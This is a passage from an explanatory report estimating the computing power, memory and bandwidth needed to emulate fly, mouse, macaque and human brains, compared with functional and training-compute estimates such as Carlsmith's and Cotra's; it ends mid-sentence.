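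Lu and colleagues also fitted their model to a person's brain activity, measured with functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen. The correlation between the simulated and measured signals exceeded 0.65 during a task in which the person evaluated images. The model has more than 10 trillion adjustable parameters, far too many to fit one by one, so the team estimated a distribution for each group of neurons and drew individual values from it. A good match to the blood signal shows that the average activity of large groups is about right, but it is little evidence that single synapses are modeled correctly.

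The team also ran a more demanding but narrower check of the program's accuracy. They placed a small, isolated network inside the large one and ran the same small network separately on an ordinary processor. The spike times matched to the millisecond for one second. This confirms that the GPUs solved the equations correctly, but it doesn't test whether the equations describe a brain.

Feng and colleagues found more irregular, clustered firing in an epileptic version of their model than in a normal one. They illustrate this with 5,638 neurons from four blocks of the cortex. They acknowledge that the output of spiking models does not yet match functional MRI signals and attribute much of the difficulty to the shortage of detailed recordings.

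Realistic wiring also makes a simulation slower. When Lu and colleagues replaced the connections from brain scans with an artificial pattern in which each block connected to only two neighbours, the simulation ran much faster with the same number of neurons and synapses. Speed records set with simpler wiring may therefore overstate how fast an emulation would run, because an emulation would have to use the connections found in the scan.

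### Whether a bigger network is worth running

Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, says researchers now know that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. Tangermann quotes him but doesn't describe the evidence.

One reason to expect small networks to behave differently from large ones is that their neurons must share inputs. If each neuron receives 10,000 synapses from random members of a network of 100,000, any two neurons have about 1,000 senders in common, which tends to make them fire together. In a network of 16 billion, they would almost never share one. But the effect is already small well below human scale. In the 230-million-neuron network on Leonardo, two neurons share about half a sender on average, so making a random network even larger would change little in this respect. The argument for simulating a whole brain must therefore depend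 on the connections between its regions, and a model is informative about these only to the extent that its wiring is accurate.

Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who also develops brain simulators, agrees that researchers can build brain-sized simulations but says these are not simulations of the brain. His objection is more about data than computing power. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) similarly says that even with far more computing power, scientists emulating a brain would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

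The builders also have practical reasons for scaling up. Feng and colleagues want to disturb a model in controlled ways to study epilepsy and neurodegeneration, and to predict how drugs affect the whole system. Wang and Aimone see the same promise but note that many neurological disorders develop over weeks or months. At the Digital Brain's best speed, simulating one month of brain activity would take more than five years.

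Wang and Aimone also expect complexity to become a bigger problem than size. The Digital Brain used identical, simplified neurons, and adding random transmitter release, learning and dendrites would require more computation even with the same number of neurons. They think that neurons could then replace synapses as the main computational load. The Fugaku model, which had 9 million neurons, or about one for every 10,000 in a human brain, was a step toward this greater complexity. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told Dueweke that it was a technical milestone that made much larger models look achievable.

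## Compute for fly, mouse and monkey brains

Researchers can check a model of an animal's brain against a living animal of the same species, and a small brain leaves them computing power for extra detail. The table shows the estimated computing power and memory needed to run three animal brains and a human brain in real time. The level 4 column is based on integrate-and-fire neurons, 0.1-millisecond steps, one spike a second and event-driven synapses. The level 5 column is based on neurons with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments each. The memory column is based on 25 bytes per synapse, and the extra compartments add little memory. The operation counts don't depend on the number format.

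| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | Level 4, FLOP/s | Level 5, FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 8 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^11 | 1.3 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 150 billion | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^14 | 3.8 terabytes |
| Macaque | 6 billion | 21 trillion | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 | 530 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 150 trillion | 5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^17 | 3.8 petabytes |

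The fly's synapse count comes from a wiring map of a whole brain. The mouse and macaque counts are much rougher. They come from multiplying the human count by ratios from Sandberg and Bostrom, 0.1 per cent for the mouse and 14 per cent for the macaque. The mouse ratio is plausible, because Zanichelli and colleagues report 523 million synapses in a mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and a whole brain that dense would have about 260 billion. The macaque ratio looks high, because a macaque has only 7 per cent as many neurons as a human, so each would need twice as many synapses as a human neuron.

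### The fly

Philip Shiu and colleagues published their spiking model of the fly brain in 2024. It includes about 127,000 neurons, just over 90 per cent of the brain's total, which is enough to meet Zanichelli and colleagues' threshold for a "whole brain" model. By the estimate in the table, an ordinary laptop is fast enough and has enough memory to run a model of this size in real time. Even an inefficient program that updated all 50 million synapses at every step would need only about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a single GPU can simulate an entire insect nervous system.

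The fly's firing rate hardly affects these figures. Some of its sensory neurons can exceed 200 spikes a second, but the brain's energy supply keeps the average low. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from its oxygen use that it has about 5.1 × 10^12 molecules of ATP to spend each second. At 9 million molecules per spike, the most that 140,000 neurons could average is

5.1 × 10^12 / (1.4 × 10^5 × 9 × 10^6) ≈ 4 spikes a second.

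The true average must be lower, because synapses and resting neurons also use energy. Even at four spikes a second, synaptic events would make up only 2 per cent of the operations.

A model that controls a body must also include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In males, adding the cord brings the total to about 166,000 neurons and raises the computation by a fifth.

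The fly is the only one of the three animals whose brain chemistry existing computers could simulate at anything near real time. The roadmap's estimate for level 6, which tracks metabolites, is 10^25 FLOP/s for a human brain. A fly's brain has a volume of about 0.04 cubic millimetres, so in proportion to volume it would need

10^25 × 0.04 / (1.2 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

That is about a fifth of El Capitan's measured speed. If the program sustained only 1 per cent of the machine's measured speed, as spiking simulations tend to, it would run about 20 times slower than real time, which is fast enough for many experiments.

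### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

For a whole mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes, using models that range from point neurons to neurons with five compartments. One large GPU can calculate that fast but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven GPUs.

The mouse and human estimates are consistent for memory but not for computation. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Multiplying the mouse memory estimate by 1,200 gives 1.2 to 2.4 petabytes, in line with the human estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes. Multiplying the mouse computation estimate by 1,200 gives 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 80 times less than the human estimate of 10^19 FLOP/s. The most likely explanation is that the human computation estimate includes an update of every synapse at every step and the mouse estimate does not.

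Researchers have run simple models the size of a mouse brain for many years. Lu and colleagues list a run of IBM's C2 simulator with 16 million neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron. The total of 128 billion synapses is close to the estimate for a whole mouse brain. The simulation ran 33.6 times slower than real time, at an average firing rate of 4.95 spikes a second.

In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation that ran at nearly the same speed but modeled each neuron in far more detail. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), their model of the mouse cortex has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments, and that one second of activity took no more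 than 32 seconds to compute. He added that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

The model is less detailed than its number of compartments suggests. According to Neulite's *Publication*, a list of papers about the simulator the team used, the neurons follow the "Perisomatic" model. In such neurons, the channels that open and close are at the cell body, and the dendrites only conduct current passively. The Japanese version of the University of Electro-Communications' announcement mentions 15 types of ion channel and a changing calcium concentration, so the model belongs to level 5. However, its dendrites cannot produce their own spikes, which are a main reason for wanting so many compartments.

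### From mouse cortex to human brain

Feng and colleagues report that the mouse simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes and reached an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Multiplying this speed by the real-time factor gives the arithmetic in one second of brain time:

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 ≈ 2.3 × 10^17 operations.

Running the model in real time would therefore take a sustained speed of 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

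The two measurements may come from different runs. GeekWire reports the 32 seconds for a simulation on the full machine, which has 158,976 nodes, 9 per cent more than Feng and colleagues report. If both runs used the same model, this difference should change the product by no more than about 9 per cent, but the error would be larger if the speed came from a test with a smaller model. The result is also closer to an upper limit than to an average, because 32 seconds was the longest time.

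The next table scales this result to a human brain in several ways.

| Scaled by | Human count | Multiple of the mouse model | FLOP/s in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 86 billion | 9,600 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| Cortical neurons only | 16 billion | 1,800 | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| Synapses, low count | 10^14 | 3,800 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Synapses, cortical count | 1.5 × 10^14 | 5,800 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| Synapses, roadmap's count | 10^15 | 38,000 | 9 × 10^21 |

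Scaling by all neurons overestimates the compute because it treats every human neuron as a cortical one. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have only a few short dendrites and don't need hundreds of compartments. With five compartments each, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would add only 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the cortex's share.

Counting cortical neurons alone probably gives too low an estimate, since a human cortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses while a neuron in the mouse model has 2,900. Neurons with more synapses generally have longer dendrites, which need more compartments to simulate. Scaling by synapses allows for both problems. The cerebellum has only about 4 per cent as many synapses as the cortex. The best estimate for a human brain at this level of detail is therefore around 10^21 FLOP/s, a tenth of the roadmap's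 printed figure for level 5 and close to the recalculated 1.2 × 10^21.

That agreement is partly luck. The roadmap assumes 10^15 compartments, and a human brain built like the mouse model, with perhaps 300 compartments per neuron, would have about 2.6 × 10^13. But each compartment in the mouse simulation used far more arithmetic than the roadmap allows:

2.3 × 10^17 / (9 × 10^6 × 300) ≈ 9 × 10^7 operations a second,

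compared with 1.2 × 10^6 for a full set of Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Passive dendrites should need even less than that. Synapses can't explain the excess, because updating all 2,900 of a neuron's synapses at every 0.1-millisecond step would add only about 1 per cent. A shorter time step could explain part of it, and so could the way the team estimated the speed.

Cremonesi and Schürmann's performance model for detailed cortical neurons gives some independent support for this total. It estimates 8.5 × 10^9 operations per neuron per second, about a third of the Fugaku figure of 2.6 × 10^10. Both figures are thousands of times higher than the compute needed for a neuron with five compartments. If a more efficient program could cut the arithmetic per compartment to what the equations require, a human brain at this level of detail might need less than 10^20 FLOP/s.

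### The macaque, and whether cost follows synapses

The macaque simulation that Golosio and colleagues used as a benchmark covers 32 areas of cortex involved in vision, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre with a natural density of neurons and synapses. It has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, about 0.1 per cent of the estimate for a whole macaque brain. On 32 GPUs, one for each area, the model ran 15 times slower than real time. Building the network took 55.5 seconds, compared with 686 seconds for an earlier version of the software. The model also fits on eight newer GPUs with 64 gigabytes each, so it needs at most 21 bytes of memory per synapse.

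At that density, 21 trillion synapses would fill about 7,000 of the newer GPUs, roughly half of those in the Leonardo supercomputer. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a 2019 run on the K computer that was already about this size.

This macaque model has almost as many synapses as the mouse cortex model, so comparing them is a good test of whether the number of synapses determines the compute required. Simulating one second of macaque activity took 32 × 15 = 480 GPU-seconds. Simulating one second of mouse activity took about 4.7 million node-seconds, nearly 10,000 times as many. Each GPU has a little over twice the peak speed of a Fugaku node, which explains very little of the gap. Most of it must come from the level of detail in each neuron, so synapse counts can't be used to compare the compute required by a point-neuron model and a model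 with hundreds of compartments per neuron.

Synapse counts work better among point-neuron models. The macaque simulation used about 20 GPU-seconds per billion synapses for each second of activity. The Digital Brain of Lu and colleagues used about 19 at its lowest firing rate, though it had some 2,000 times as many synapses. Per million neurons, the two differ elevenfold, with 116 GPU-seconds for the macaque and 11 for the Digital Brain. The close match per synapse shouldn't be taken too literally, because the simulations used different chips and time steps, and the Digital Brain's synapse count may be too high by a factor of two. But synapse counts are clearly a better guide to compute than neuron counts.

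For detailed models of whole brains, it matters less whether compute is scaled by neurons or by synapses. At the Fugaku rate per neuron, a macaque brain would need 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Scaling the human estimate down to 14 per cent, based on cortical synapse counts, gives 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. For a whole mouse brain, the two methods give 1.8 × 10^18 and 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. These comparisons can't show which method is right, because no one has run a detailed model of either brain.

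Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain could fit on Fugaku, which has 5.1 petabytes of memory, or about 850 kilobytes for each of the brain's 6 billion neurons. The detailed neuron models that Cremonesi and Schürmann analysed take 2.9 megabytes each, so his claim depends on a program that uses less memory or on smaller cells outside the cortex. The simulation would have 670 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex model. If each neuron needed the same amount of computation, one second of activity would take nearly six hours to simulate.

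### What each animal could settle

The fly is the best of the three for finding out how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers could simulate one complete wiring map at several levels of detail and see at which level adding more stops changing the behaviour. Flies could also be used to test whether an emulation captures an individual. Zanichelli and colleagues note that genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, that persist for days. A laboratory could measure this preference in several flies, scan their brains and check whether each model has the same preference as the original fly. Male flies also learn to court less after a female rejects them, so a similar experiment could test whether a scan preserves a memory.

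As with the worm, a failure could come from wrong synapse strengths as well as missing detail. A success would be easier to interpret but might not carry over to mammals. A fly neuron has about 360 synapses on average, whereas a mouse cortical neuron has thousands, spread over long dendrites where inputs can interact.

The mouse is better suited to questions about dendrites. Researchers could simulate the same cortical network three times, with point neurons, with passive dendrites as on Fugaku, and with active channels throughout, then compare the results with recordings. They can already record about a million cortical neurons at once, but most of the wiring is still unmapped. The largest mapped piece is 0.2 per cent of the mouse brain, and current projects aim for 2 to 3 per cent.

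Emulating a macaque would be less useful for choosing a level of detail, because each experiment would take far more computing and scanning. It could, however, show whether a level that worked in mice still works in a larger brain with many specialised visual areas. The existing macaque model can't be used to test this, because it contains only a small patch of each area and was not built from a map of one monkey's synapses.

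### From a working simulation to a tested emulation

Arkhipov told GeekWire that running a brain model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The mouse cortex model covers about a seventh of the mouse's neurons, has no long-term plasticity or neuromodulators, and receives only simple sensory input. The Allen Institute supplied its cell properties and wiring from databases rather than from a scan of one animal.

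Golosio and colleagues tested their macaque simulation by comparing its spike statistics with those from the previous version of their software. Their group had earlier compared that version with one for ordinary processors. These comparisons check the program but not the simulation's biological accuracy, which would have to be checked against recordings from monkeys.

Suitable recordings are scarce even for the fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Air-filled tubes in the fly's brain distort the light that microscopes depend on. One team removed some of these tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each point in the image was about 10 micrometres deep, while typical neurons in the central brain have cell bodies only 2 to 6 micrometres across.

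Even with better recordings, different sets of parameters can produce the same activity, so a model could match everything an experimenter had recorded and still respond wrongly in a new situation. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and compare the effects in the animal and the model. They recommend doing this first in worms, young zebrafish and flies, and combining recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual.

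Forecasts for simulating a mouse brain are about three decades earlier than forecasts for emulating one. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, Igarashi expects a cell-by-cell simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034. The median neuroscientist surveyed in *What are memories made of?* gave a 50% chance of a mouse emulation by about 2065.

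## Compute to copy a brain and compute to match its abilities

"Brain compute" can mean any of three quantities. The first is the speed, in FLOP/s, needed to run a brain emulation. The second is the speed, also in FLOP/s, needed to match the brain's abilities by any method, and an estimate of it is called a functional estimate. The third is the total number of operations, in FLOP, needed to train an AI system to have those abilities.

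The compute needed to run a system and the compute needed to train it are easy to confuse and can differ enormously. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) mentions an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took 10^19 FLOP to train.

Carlsmith focuses on the functional estimate. He looks for a computing speed high enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as solving a complex programming problem within an hour or getting a perfect score on the Putnam mathematics competition. He compares this to planning a bridge by studying an existing one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. His definition covers only inputs and outputs, so a system could meet it without being conscious or continuing the life of a particular person.

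### Scaling up from the retina

The best-known functional estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and about a million of its cells send signals down the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, treats each of these cells as reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

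10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions a second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling by volume gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. The difference between instructions and floating-point operations is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The factor of 100,000 is one of them. It implies a retina of 0.015 cubic centimetres. Carlsmith quotes measurements from Rahul Sarpeshkar that give 0.4 cubic centimetres, which would reduce the total to about 4 × 10^12. Anders Sandberg objected in 1998 that the retina and the brain are built too differently to compare fairly by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

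Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells produce in response to natural images. Carlsmith roughly estimates that two of these networks would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. The table uses his ratios to scale both approaches up to a brain.

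| Scaled by | Brain-to-retina ratio | From edge and motion detection | From networks that predict spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |
| Volume or mass | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

The two approaches give compute estimates for the same tissue that differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Some of the gap comes from retinal functions Moravec left out, and some probably comes from networks that are larger than they need to be. The goals also differ, because a vision program only has to find edges, while the networks have to produce the same spikes as the cells, which is closer to what an emulation does.

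Ralph Merkle published several estimates in 1989. According to Carlsmith, Merkle got 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second from a retina calculation like Moravec's. He got 10^16 by counting 10^15 synapses at 10 impulses a second, and 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations a second from the energy that spikes use. Only the retina figure is a functional estimate, since the other two count events in the brain regardless of what those events achieve.

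In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave separate estimates of the compute needed to match a brain's abilities and to copy a brain. Software that located sounds used 10^11 calculations a second, and he assumed it did the work of a thousandth of the brain, which implies 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum used 10^8 calculations a second, or 10^4 per neuron, which implies 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. For a simulation that would preserve someone's personality, he estimated up to 10^19 calculations a second. That figure assumes 10^14 connections that each handle 200 signals a second, with 1,000 calculations per signal. At an average of one signal a second, the same method gives 10^17.

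### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities. He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another.

| Process | Quantity | FLOP for each | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second | 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
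| Neurons "deciding" whether to fire | 10^11 neurons | 100 to 10^6 per second | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Learning | 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second | less than 1 to 100 | up to 10^17 |
| Glia, neuromodulators and other signals | | | little extra |

One FLOP per synaptic event is enough to add the synapse's weight to the neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 FLOP also covers how a synapse's effect rises and fades, which Sarpeshkar put at 40 FLOP, and other complications. For firing, the low figure is based on a simple threshold calculation every 10 milliseconds, and the high figure on a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model. The allowance for learning is similar to that for signalling because several common learning rules at most double the compute needed to run a network, though Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties. He expects glia to add little compute, partly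 because, by one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

Dendrites could make the total much higher. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to do this accurately, which comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a far smaller network was enough. Carlsmith treats this as suggestive but weak evidence, because Beniaguev's team thought that a smaller network might work as well.

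He also describes a reason to expect dendrites to add little compute. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each branch can only combine its own inputs. A neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function takes about 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises this to 1,120. But this comparison assumes the program processes every input at every step. If each input spikes once a second, only about one of the 1,000 is active in any millisecond, and recalculating 100 branches every millisecond would take hundreds of times more compute than adding up the spikes.

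On balance, Carlsmith finds the reasons to think his range is too high more convincing than the reasons to think it is too low. One reason is that counting a machine's parts can greatly overestimate what it does. NVIDIA's V100 processor has about 2 × 10^10 transistors switching up to 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but it can do only about 10^14. Another reason is redundancy in the brain. One study he cites found that about ten variables could describe the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons.

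His functional method covers the retina and the visual cortex. For the visual cortex, he uses an image classifier of about human accuracy, which takes 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. His middle case assumes that the classifier does the work of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain and would need 100 times more compute to be as reliable as a person, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases give 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He admits that the percentages are largely invented and may not be meaningful.

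The limit method starts from the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. At that energy per bit, the brain's power supply allows at most about 10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. This is an upper bound on the compute needed to match the brain's abilities only if each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP can replace that operation. Most of the physicists Carlsmith asked found these conditions plausible.

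The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated that the brain sends 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 messages a second, then used the ratio of messages to arithmetic in a few supercomputers to convert this to between 10^16 and a few times 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check the method. There is little evidence for its main assumption, that a brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a supercomputer.

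He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

### From running a system to training it

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his figures in a 2020 draft report that estimated training compute from several "biological anchors". The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. It multiplies the brain's speed by about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds:

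10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems since neurons first evolved, and comes to about 10^41 FLOP. Between these lie anchors based on how artificial networks learn. They assume a network that runs at roughly the brain's speed, estimate from its size how many training samples it needs, and calculate

training FLOP = FLOP/s × seconds per sample × number of samples.

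The length of a sample is how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. At 10^15 FLOP/s, an illustrative 10^13 samples would take 10^28 FLOP if each lasted one second and 3.6 × 10^31 FLOP if each lasted one hour. Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra spread her probabilities over several.

One objection to the lifetime anchor is that evolution has already done part of the training of a baby's brain. The usual reply is that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify the strengths of 10^14 synapses. But the genome could still hold a very good learning procedure, and artificial systems have often learned much less efficiently than people. The Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, 27 times as many as someone would play at ten a day for fifty years.

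In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected more generally that the brain's computing is a poor guide to what an AI system needs, because the two use computing in such different ways and a better algorithm can change the requirement enormously. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation Cotra worked for, answered that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a date. This is a fair defence, but it gives up much of the method's precision, since the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude.

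Training runs have since passed the lifetime anchor. The Colossus cluster, running for 90 days at a third of its peak speed, could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 260 times the lifetime anchor. AI systems in 2026 write complex software and have proved theorems far harder than any Putnam problem, so these abilities evidently do not require anywhere near 10^41 FLOP. This doesn't confirm the lifetime anchor, however, because the systems that companies trained with about 10^24 FLOP around 2022 were much weaker.

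Running these systems can take relatively little computing. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it reads or writes. A model with 10^11 active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second therefore uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. That may not be enough for everything a person can do, including seeing, moving and learning from a few examples.

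Forecasters now rely on the anchors much less. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date about ten years earlier, and later forecasts such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* have depended more on measured trends, especially the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Once machines have an ability, there is less reason to infer its requirements from the brain.

### Why a copy should need more

The argument that emulation needs more compute than a functional match has three premises. The first is that an emulation must reproduce the brain's internal activity, while a functional match need only reproduce the results. The second is that some of that activity is unnecessary for the results, at least on a computer. The third is that an emulation can't replace the unnecessary activity with a more efficient method and still be an emulation at that level of detail.

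Mental arithmetic is an extreme example. A computer multiplies two 32-bit numbers in one operation. If a person takes 30 seconds to do it, an emulation that uses 5.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the event-driven figure for simple neurons, performs 1.6 × 10^17 operations for the same multiplication and may make a mistake, as a person may.

The first premise is true by definition, and the third nearly is. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to mix levels of detail, so it could replace a circuit whose function is fully understood with a more efficient program. But few circuits outside the senses and the control of movement are understood that well.

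The second premise is an empirical claim, and its truth may vary from task to task. Evolution had to build brains from slow, unreliable cells, fit them inside a skull and run them on very little energy. Engineers face fewer of these limits, so they should be able to leave out some of the brain's machinery, such as groups of neurons that repeat one signal to overcome noise. But Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's report, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, a system that also had to match the brain at those tasks would save little compute.

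The minimum compute needed to match the brain's abilities can't exceed what a working emulation needs, because the emulation would itself perform all the tasks. The size of the gap depends on how detailed the emulation is. At level 4 it may be small. The estimate of 5.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for an event-driven emulation falls inside Carlsmith's range, as expected, since his mechanistic method counts nearly the same operations: one addition per synaptic event and a simple update for each neuron. An emulation with hundreds of compartments per neuron needs around 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times his central estimate.

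### When nobody has the algorithm

Carlsmith repeatedly notes that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities only with the right software, "which may be very hard to create". Emulation doesn't require finding that software, because it needs only the brain's parts and their local rules, so it could be easier overall even if it took far more compute to run.

The strength of this case depends on whether more computing power makes the algorithm easier to find. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. The economist Robin Hanson asked him whose hardware he meant (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). If the typical researcher's computer set the pace, Hanson said, one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Like Moravec, Kurzweil expected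 the software to follow the hardware. Dettmers (2015) gives the example of deep learning, whose main ideas date from the 1990s but were impractical until researchers could run them on GPUs.

Progress since then has favoured Moravec and Kurzweil on this point. Large training runs produce useful algorithms that nobody designed in detail, while emulation still depends on scans and measurements that don't exist for any human brain. Emulation has lost much of its advantage as a way to get general problem-solving ability, but it keeps its advantage for preserving a particular person, which functional estimates don't cover.

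### Whether an emulation could run on one GPU

A single modern AI chip peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the same as Carlsmith's central figure for matching the brain's abilities. His figures assume that memory and communication never hold the processor back, so he warns against using them to conclude that one GPU could match those abilities. They are even weaker evidence that one GPU could run an emulated brain in real time.

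Those are the main limits for an emulation. The table shows how many large GPUs it would take to meet each requirement of an event-driven model with simple neurons, 10^14 synapses and a firing rate of one spike a second. It assumes that each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, and that it sustains 1 per cent of its peak speed, which is typical of large brain simulations.

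| Resource | Needed in real time | One GPU | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at peak speed | 5.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 |
| Arithmetic at 1 per cent of peak | 5.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^13 FLOP/s | 530 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.7 × 10^16 bytes/s | 8 × 10^12 bytes/s | 5,900 |
| Memory, 25 bytes per synapse | 2.5 petabytes | 288 gigabytes | 8,700 |
| Memory, 4.5 bytes per synapse | 0.45 petabytes | 288 gigabytes | 1,600 |

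So the claim is wrong by a factor of thousands for the simplest kind of emulation, and multi-compartment models would also need far more arithmetic.

It is harder to dismiss as a guess about a functional match. A system with one 8-bit parameter for each of 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of about 350 of these GPUs, but an AI system need not have as many parameters as a brain has synapses. One GPU can hold a model with more than 200 billion 8-bit parameters, and models of that size already do some of the tasks on Carlsmith's list.

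## Running an emulation slower or faster than real time

Running an emulation slower than real time reduces the arithmetic, memory bandwidth and spike traffic it needs each second, but not the memory capacity, because the machine still has to hold every synapse. A spiking emulation that needs 8,700 GPUs for their memory would need just as many at a tenth of real-time speed. Running an emulation faster increases the arithmetic, bandwidth and traffic requirements but not the memory capacity. Message delays between processors eventually limit the speed, and extra hardware can't raise that limit.

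### Why slow emulations waste memory

A subjective hour is one hour of simulated brain time, and a slower emulation occupies its memory for longer to produce one. Let r be the real-time factor, M the number of processors needed to hold the model, and B the number needed to supply its memory bandwidth in real time. The machine then needs either M or B/r processors, whichever is larger. A subjective hour lasts r hours, so it uses

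r × max(M, B/r) = max(rM, B) processor-hours.

The event-driven model on LineShine needs 78,000 processors for capacity and 12,000 for bandwidth.

| Speed | Real-time factor | Processors | Processor-hours per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times slower | 100 | 78,000 | 7.8 million |
| 10 times slower | 10 | 78,000 | 780,000 |
| Real time | 1 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| 6.5 times faster | 0.15 | 78,000 | 12,000 |
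| 10 times faster | 0.1 | 120,000 | 12,000 |

In real time, the model uses only about 15 per cent of the available bandwidth. It can therefore run at up to 6.5 times real time on the same number of processors, which reduces the processor-hours per subjective hour. Below that speed, halving the speed doubles the processor-hours per subjective hour. The table leaves out communication between processors, so the estimates in the faster rows are optimistic.

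### Keeping the synapses on disk

A slow emulation could keep its synapses on drives and read them only when a neuron fires. Suppose 1,000 solid-state drives hold the model's 2.5 petabytes, each drive reads 7 gigabytes a second, and each neuron's synapses sit together in one place. At one spike a second per neuron, the program reads about 2.5 petabytes for each second of brain time, which takes

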